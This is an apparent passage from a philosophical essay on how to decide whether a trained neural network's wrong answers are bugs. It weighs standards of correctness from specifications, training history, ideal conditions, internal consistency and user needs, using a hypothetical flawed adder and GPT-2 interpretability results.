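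Defenders of dispositions usually reply that only answers given under ideal or normal conditions should count. Kripke's sceptic thought this reply would fail however the conditions were described. A purely physical description might include having an enormous brain and a very long life, and nobody knows what people would answer under those conditions. Describing the conditions in terms of people's intentions assumes what needs explaining.

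Jared Warren (2020) offered a more modest version. A person means addition if, under normal conditions, they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as the number of questions grows. Conditions are normal when the person is clear-headed and not drunk, exhausted or affected by strange chemicals. These criteria don't refer to what the person means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection is that someone could meet all of them while meaning another function and getting it wrong. Ruling that out seems to require adding that the person means addition, which makes the definition circular.

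The reply does work for some faults. Suppose an adder misreads a 9 as its second input only when it overheats. We can define its normal conditions by a temperature limit, without referring to sums, and below that limit it always adds correctly. The original flawed adder misreads the 9 at every temperature. If it gets all 100 inputs equally often, it produces about one wrong sum for every nine right ones, and it reliably computes a + min(b, 8). The definition would fit addition only if a 9 as the second input counted as an abnormal condition, and the only reason to count it as one is that the answers don't match the true sums.

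Another defence, from C. B. Martin and John Heil, is that something can interfere with a disposition without removing it. On this view, a person who makes a slip is still disposed to add. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, accept this when the interference comes from outside, such as a loud noise that makes someone forget to carry, but reject it when the interference is a lasting part of the person. They give the example of a pile of uranium large enough to melt down. The uranium keeps that disposition even if a safety mechanism stands ready to drop in rods that stop the reaction, but the uranium, rods and mechanism together have no disposition to melt down. Other philosophers think a thing can contain the source of its own interference and still keep the disposition.

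If Handfield and Bird are right, the same distinction applies to the machine that computes 12 and then subtracts 1. The inner component is disposed to add, but the machine as a whole is not. Removing the subtracting part leaves an adder, and whether that counts as a repair depends on what the whole machine was for.

David Lewis proposed that some functions are more natural than others, so that a person whose answers fit both plus and quus means plus. This wouldn't show that the flawed adder is adding, because on Lewis's principle the correct interpretation is the most natural one that fits the evidence, and ordinary addition conflicts with ten of the machine's answers. Philosophers have also questioned whether naturalness, which Lewis introduced to explain similarity and laws of nature, applies to mathematical functions.

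Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was that a community can say someone means addition if the person's answers agree with its own often enough and the wrong ones aren't too bizarre. By this test the flawed adder would probably count as an adder that makes mistakes, since it gets 90 sums right and misses the others by one. But a community that played the score-keeping game would find no mistakes in the same answers.

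## Where could a standard of correctness for a trained network come from?

A shopkeeper and a player of the score-keeping game can agree about everything inside the flawed adder and still disagree about whether it makes mistakes, because their standards of correctness come from outside the machine. For a trained network, a standard could come from the designers' specification, the training history, the network's performance under better conditions, the consistency of its parts, or the purposes of its users. The same component can be correct by a standard from one source and wrong by a standard from another, so anyone who calls a network's behaviour a bug needs to name their source.

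### How a machine can compute the wrong thing

Philosophers call it miscomputation when a machine computes something it shouldn't. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, points out that a machine with a dead battery doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing at all. Explaining miscomputation therefore requires saying what the system computes, what it should compute, and how the two can differ.

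In Tucker's view, what a system computes depends only on its internal structure, which fixes the output it would give for each input. What it should compute depends at least partly on outside facts, such as a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or the system's role in something larger. The two can differ when an engineer intends one function but builds another, or when damage changes what a part does without changing what it is for.

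A mechanistic explanation only helps explain what the system computes, so more detail about the adder couldn't settle whether its ten answers were mistakes. Tucker also allows that two people may intend different functions for the same device, so it can miscompute by one person's norm but not by the other's. On this view, the shopkeeper and the player can both be right.

Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher of computing, holds instead that something computes only if computing is one of its purposes. This has the advantage of ruling out solar systems, which nobody built or uses to compute anything, but Tucker objects that it makes broken machines hard to describe. Suppose three machines of the same kind should all output a low voltage for a certain input. One does, another outputs 9 volts, and the last outputs nothing. They share a purpose but differ in what they compute, so the purpose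 can't determine what a broken machine computes. Researchers who want to explain a network's errors similarly need a description of how it works that doesn't presuppose the right answers.

Fresco and Primiero, in *Miscomputation* (2013), distinguished errors of functioning, in which a physical part fails, from errors of design, in which every part works but somebody planned or programmed the system badly. They counted both as miscomputation. Dewhurst, in *Mechanistic miscomputation* (2014), replied that a mistake by the programmer or anyone else can't make a machine in good physical order miscompute, because the machine still does exactly what it was programmed to do.

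In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) later rejected errors of functioning too. Suppose a logic gate is meant to output 1 only when both inputs are 1, but its sensitivity drifts until it outputs 1 when either input is 1. Dewhurst would call the gate a malfunctioning component, but would say that it computes "or" correctly, because its new structure embodies that rule.

Much of this dispute is about the word "miscomputation". Dewhurst accepts that what people usually call miscomputation is a mismatch between what a system does and what it is supposed to do, which is close to Tucker's definition. The more useful argument against the word is practical. Using a single name for programming errors, manufacturing defects and worn-out parts hides the fact that they need different repairs.

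### A network that nobody programmed

A trained network can have errors of functioning. For example, an electrical fault might change one of its stored weights, and reloading the original file would repair it. But GPT-2's 884 errors on the Mary-and-John sentences occur in every intact copy of the model.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, call an individual artifact, such as a screwdriver or starter motor, dysfunctional if it is less reliable or effective than we can justifiably expect of its type. They argue that copies of a program can't be dysfunctional in this sense, because they are all alike. A badly designed program may fail to do what its makers wanted and still correctly follow the design they accidentally gave it.

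It is hard to treat a trained network's errors as errors of design, because nobody designed the steps in which they occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a computing system as a stack of levels: an intention, a specification, an algorithm, source code, machine code and the physical run. Each level sets the standard for the one below it, so a programmer locates a bug in ordinary software by looking for the level that departs from the one above.

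The makers of a trained network know what they intend it to do and may have a loose specification. They also have the source code that trains and runs it, but no written algorithm to compare with what the weights do. People can therefore judge the network's answers against the intention, but they have no description of what each component is supposed to do. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) describes the consequence for engineers, who cannot trace a network's misbehavior to a line of code because the cause is spread across its weights.

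Engineers' catalogues of faults in deep learning systems mostly list choices that people made. Training is the largest category in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), and it includes poor data, badly chosen settings and an unsuitable loss. The faults in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) are similar. In one, somebody trained a network on Conway's Game of Life with the wrong loss function and a poor learning rate. These are bugs in the ordinary sense, because we can compare what someone did with what they were trying to do. They may explain why a network turned out badly, but they don't identify a component that fails to perform its function.

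Floridi and colleagues' comparison might still work if the "type" were a training recipe instead of a finished network. Gross and colleagues' 151 networks shared a recipe, so it would be reasonable to call the least accurate of them dysfunctional by the standard of the rest. But someone still has to decide what counts as an error. And if every run produced an adder that misread a second 9, none would be worse than the others.

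### What the designers specified

A specification is most useful when it is precise and written in advance. Floridi and colleagues use the example of a factorial program that returns 1 for an input of 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the number one below it. If a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the multiplication sign, the program would return 7 for an input of 3 instead of 6. Nobody could reasonably defend this as a different algorithm working correctly, because anyone can compare the faulty line with the specification.

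The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the computer scientist Raymond Turner's distinction between a model and a specification. The two can contain the same information, but when a system doesn't match its description, people correct the description if it is a model and the system if it is a specification. "It computes a + min(b, 8)" could be either. The formula gives 11 for 3 + 9. If the machine answered 12, the formula would be false as an explanation of the adder, but as the rule of the game it would still hold and the machine would need repair. A mechanistic explanation is a model in this sense, so it can't also serve as the standard for the machine it describes.

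Trained networks often have vague specifications. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating "Russia" as "Mordor" from Ukrainian to Russian, and the Russian foreign minister's name as "sad little horse". It had learned these translations from the way some Ukrainians wrote after Russia annexed Crimea. In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) imagines students arguing over whether this was an error. One says the system followed its learning algorithm. Another doubts that Google's specification was to run a learning algorithm on whatever Ukrainians had posted online. A third suggests that the real specification was to translate accurately, but the first student calls that "more of a marketing slogan than a specification".

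The class then considers how Google might have fixed the problem. The fault was in the data if its engineers only removed the offending text, but in the design if they changed the algorithm. One student finds it strange that the nature of an error should depend on how somebody later fixed it. The student also observes that nobody could have listed "Mordor" in advance as an inaccurate translation. People often discover what they meant by a specification only when a system violates it.

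Angius and Plebe (2023), in *From Coding To Curing*, conclude that deep learning models don't comply with requested specifications, and that we should test their validity by experiment rather than assess their correctness. This seems right about a network's components but too strong about its answers. Anyone can compare the adder's 100 outputs with a written requirement, even though nobody derived its weights from that requirement.

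By this standard, the adder's ten answers are errors if its makers asked for ordinary sums. But a specification that covers only the answers doesn't require any component to store a 9 as 9, so a machine that stored it as 8 and added the missing 1 later would still meet the specification.

### What training favoured

Biologists say that a heart can malfunction even though nobody designed it. According to one family of theories, a biological part gets its function from its history: natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, so a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning. These theories are attractive for neural networks because they could assign functions to components that nobody specified. Training keeps and strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so a component's function would be whatever it did that lowered the loss.

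The analogy is loose because training adjusts a single network instead of selecting among many, but it still gives a sensible result in some cases. Suppose the adder's training data contained true sums for all 100 inputs. Training kept the component for the second digit because passing on the digit helped the network answer correctly. Storing 9 as 8 only raised the loss, so it is a malfunction when judged by the component's history.

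With other training data, the same weights would get a different verdict.

| Labels in training for sums with a second 9 | Answer that training favoured for 3 + 9 | Verdict from the training history |
|---|---|---|
| True sums | 12 | The component malfunctions |
| One too low, for the game | 11 | The component works |
| One too low, by a typing error | 11 | The component works |
| No such sums | None | No verdict |

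The typing error is the hardest case for this standard. The network's odd behaviour is exactly what training rewarded, although its makers never wanted it. They could say that the labels were wrong and retrain the network on corrected ones, but searching it for a part that had failed to learn would waste their time. Google Translate's "Mordor" was probably an error of this kind.

Dewhurst borrows the idea of a mismatch from the philosopher Justin Garson. A child who grows up in an abusive home may become aggressive to cope, and later be diagnosed with conduct disorder in a safer place. Garson suggests calling this a mismatch instead of a malfunction, since a well-functioning system has ended up in the wrong environment. An adder trained for the game and then installed in a shop would be a mismatch in the same sense. The label is useful because it draws attention to the change of setting,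 which no one could discover by inspecting the weights.

If the training data contained no sums with 9 as the second digit, the training history gives no basis for calling the ten answers right or wrong. "Add the digits" and "add the digits, with the second capped at 8" would have had the same loss throughout training, which is close to Kripke's argument about plus and quus. The same may often be true of errors on other unfamiliar inputs.

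Training can also favour things that people would hesitate to call functions. In the modular-addition network, memorised answers lowered the training loss before they interfered with the general algorithm. If the function of GPT-2's copy-suppressing head is to suppress copying, it is still performing that function on the many tokens where it raises the loss. A component's present effects may differ from the reason it formed, so researchers who rely on training history need the training data and, ideally, saved copies of the network from different stages.

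### What the network can do under better conditions

People often excuse a mistake by saying that someone knew the answer but was tired or nervous. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, defend a version of this distinction between competence and performance for language models. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A competent model can still perform badly because of what they call auxiliary factors.

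One of their examples is an experimental language model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few passes it preferred "jars", which makes no sense, but after more passes it preferred "glow sticks". The weights didn't change, so the early mistake was hardly evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

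The auxiliary factor most relevant to bugs is mechanistic interference, in which another process disrupts a network's mechanism for solving a problem. Millière and Rathkopf's main example is the memorisation that interfered with modular addition. They also describe trained networks that have both a general algorithm and a more approximate one that may interfere with it.

They decide whether something is auxiliary by looking at where the failure comes from. A failure counts against the system's competence only if its cause lies in the parts that explain the system's successes. This test distinguishes two versions of the adder that give identical answers. In the version that stores 9 as 8, the component that causes the errors is also essential to the correct sums, so the machine isn't competent to add a second 9. In the version that finds the right sum and then subtracts 1, a separate part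 causes the errors, so the machine is competent but suffers from interference.

This is a real use for mechanistic evidence, but it assumes that ordinary addition counts as success. For someone playing the game, the subtracting part makes the machine succeed on a second 9. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence explicitly includes a standard of success, so it can't be the source of one.

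Choosing which conditions count as ideal can also build in a standard of correctness. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or surpassed the average person on analogy puzzles about strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell reordered the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Both sides could accept the same scores, but no score could settle their disagreement about whether counting was part of the ability or an unfair obstacle to it.

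Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating a network as incompetent just because it works differently from a person. A network that adds by rotating around a circle isn't doing column addition badly. They care whether the method is general, so they would not count a memorised table of sums as competence. That criterion is of little use for the adder, which has only 100 possible inputs and could store a complete table.

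### What the rest of the system does

Researchers can sometimes find a bug without knowing what is correct. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues did this for operating systems, whose rules are often undocumented, by looking for code that implied contradictory beliefs on the part of its programmers. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer, which holds the location of some data, was empty, and if it was, tried to use the data anyway. A programmer can't sensibly have believed both that the pointer was empty and that it was safe to use.

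Where there was no outright contradiction, Engler and colleagues relied on frequency. If programmers follow one operation with another in 999 cases out of 1,000, the remaining case is probably a mistake, but if they do so only once, the pairing is probably a coincidence. Their programs found hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD without starting from a specification of either system.

A similar check would find most of the flawed adder's errors. Suppose an analyst who had never seen a correct sum tested whether the order of the digits affected the answer. Of the 45 pairs of different digits, the machine gives the same answer in both orders for 36 and conflicting answers for the nine that include a 9. For example, it gives 11 for 3 + 9 and 12 for 9 + 3. The check would miss 9 + 9, which is the same in either order. Someone who could look inside the machine would also see that the two input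 components store 19 of their 20 possible digits as entered.

But the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. Engler and colleagues faced the same limitation in another driver, which used a pointer before checking whether it was null. The right fix was to delete the check if the pointer could never be null, and to correct the earlier use if it could. Similarly, an analyst who knew only that the adder gave different answers for 3 + 9 and 9 + 3 could make it consistent by changing either one.

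Engler and colleagues also had to supply templates for the rules, such as "<a> must be paired with <b>", and assume that programmers wanted safe code. A template that tests whether order matters works well for addition but badly for subtraction. In the score-keeping game, the second place has a special rule, so players should expect the nine conflicts.

Applying this idea to neural networks raises a further problem. When programmers depart from their own habits, the departure is likely to be a slip, because the habits are evidence of what they meant. A network's regularities are evidence only of what training produced, and some exceptions to them are right. For example, a language model may form most English past tenses by adding "-ed" but correctly give "went" for "go", and making it consistent would introduce a mistake. Inconsistency is therefore a good reason to inspect a component, but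 it is weak evidence of a bug by itself.

### What the users need

The owner of a machine may care little about its specification or history. Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction to gaps between the function the designer intended and the user's purpose. When one person uses a machine for one stated purpose, that purpose is a good standard of correctness. A shopkeeper who needs ordinary totals has good reason to replace the adder's stored 8 with a 9, whatever its makers wanted.

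The machine wasn't necessarily broken when the shopkeeper bought it. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a telephone used as a doorstop. If it fails to hold the door, it is unsuitable, but it isn't a malfunctioning doorstop. Similarly, a machine sold for the game may be unsuitable for adding up the shopkeeper's bills without malfunctioning.

Purposes also conflict and change. Dewhurst observes that a computer virus makes its host malfunction from the owner's point of view, but works very well from the virus writer's. Users can also turn an error into a requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gmail's "resend" function as one that emerged from an earlier incorrect design or use.

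Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, proposes that a machine-learning system's standard of correctness should come from where its users' requirements converge in a particular setting. This approach suits systems whose purposes shift after release better than a fixed specification does, and it explains why a standard can be public without being written into the weights. It is less helpful when requirements don't converge. If the shopkeeper and the players share one adder, their requirements conflict on ten inputs, and someone will have to choose between them or provide a switch.

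### Networks with a program built in

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by making networks whose algorithm they know. Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training, so the researcher knows which component carries out each step. InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of small, semi-synthetic transformers that get their weights from training but are also forced to follow a chosen program. Training repeatedly swaps the activity of a component between two inputs, makes the corresponding swap in the program, and adjusts the weights until the outputs match. It also penalizes the network if swapping the supposedly unused parts changes its answer.

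These networks allow a much cleaner test of explanations on errors. A researcher could build one adder that stores a second 9 as 8 and another that subtracts 1 at the end, then see whether a circuit-finding method recovers the right mechanism in each. Both adders give the same 100 answers, so a method that matched only the answers could do no better than guess which mechanism each one uses. If a circuit had low error agreement, the researcher could also check whether it left out the planted fault or contained it but was disrupted by ablation, which is hard to determine in GPT-2.

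Knowing the program doesn't remove every ambiguity. Miller and colleagues found a connection that mattered under one ablation but not under another in a toy transformer compiled from a known program with Tracr.

Success on networks with built-in algorithms may not carry over to ordinary ones. Compiled weights have none of the memorised answers, overlapping features or weak side influences that training tends to leave behind. InterpBench's weights are more natural, but the penalty on unused parts suppresses stray influences that might cause errors in an ordinary model. Many of GPT-2's errors on the Mary-and-John sentences depended on which object was being given, a factor no one would think to include in a program for finding the right name. Only the hand-built circuits passed Shi and colleagues' strict tests, which is another reason for caution.

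These networks also don't show how to recognize a bug from the weights. One person could compile a + min(b, 8) for the game, another could deliberately make an adder misread b = 9 as 8, and the two networks could have identical weights. We could tell which one contained a bug only by asking the people who built them.

### What to report with an explanation

Researchers who explain a network's behaviour should state what standard they used to decide which answers were right, and who set it. They should report the explanation's agreement with the model separately for correct answers and errors, along with the ablation results. If they call the behaviour a "bug", they should also say what it departs from, because the evidence and the sensible repair both depend on that.

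| Bug relative to | Evidence to provide | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A label | The labels and the reasons for them | Check the label before changing the network |
| A specification | What the makers or users asked for, and when | Change the network, or revise the specification if it left something out |
| A training history | The data, the loss and, if possible, saved copies from training | Retrain or edit the network if it departs from what training favoured |

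A good report on the flawed adder might state that the labels are ordinary sums, that explanation B matches all 90 right answers and all ten wrong ones, and that setting the second component to 9 corrects the ten errors. If the makers left no specification and the training data contained no sums whose second number is 9, the report should call the misreading a bug only relative to the labels.

The same format would make claims about GPT-2 more modest. Zhang and colleagues counted errors on the Mary-and-John sentences relative to a label, the name of the person receiving the object. Nobody specified how the heads that read the object should behave. OpenAI trained the model to predict web text, and the experiments don't establish whether that training favoured the heads' influence on the answer. Researchers can therefore say that these heads contribute to answers that don't match the label,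 but they don't yet have evidence that the heads depart from a specification or from what training favoured.
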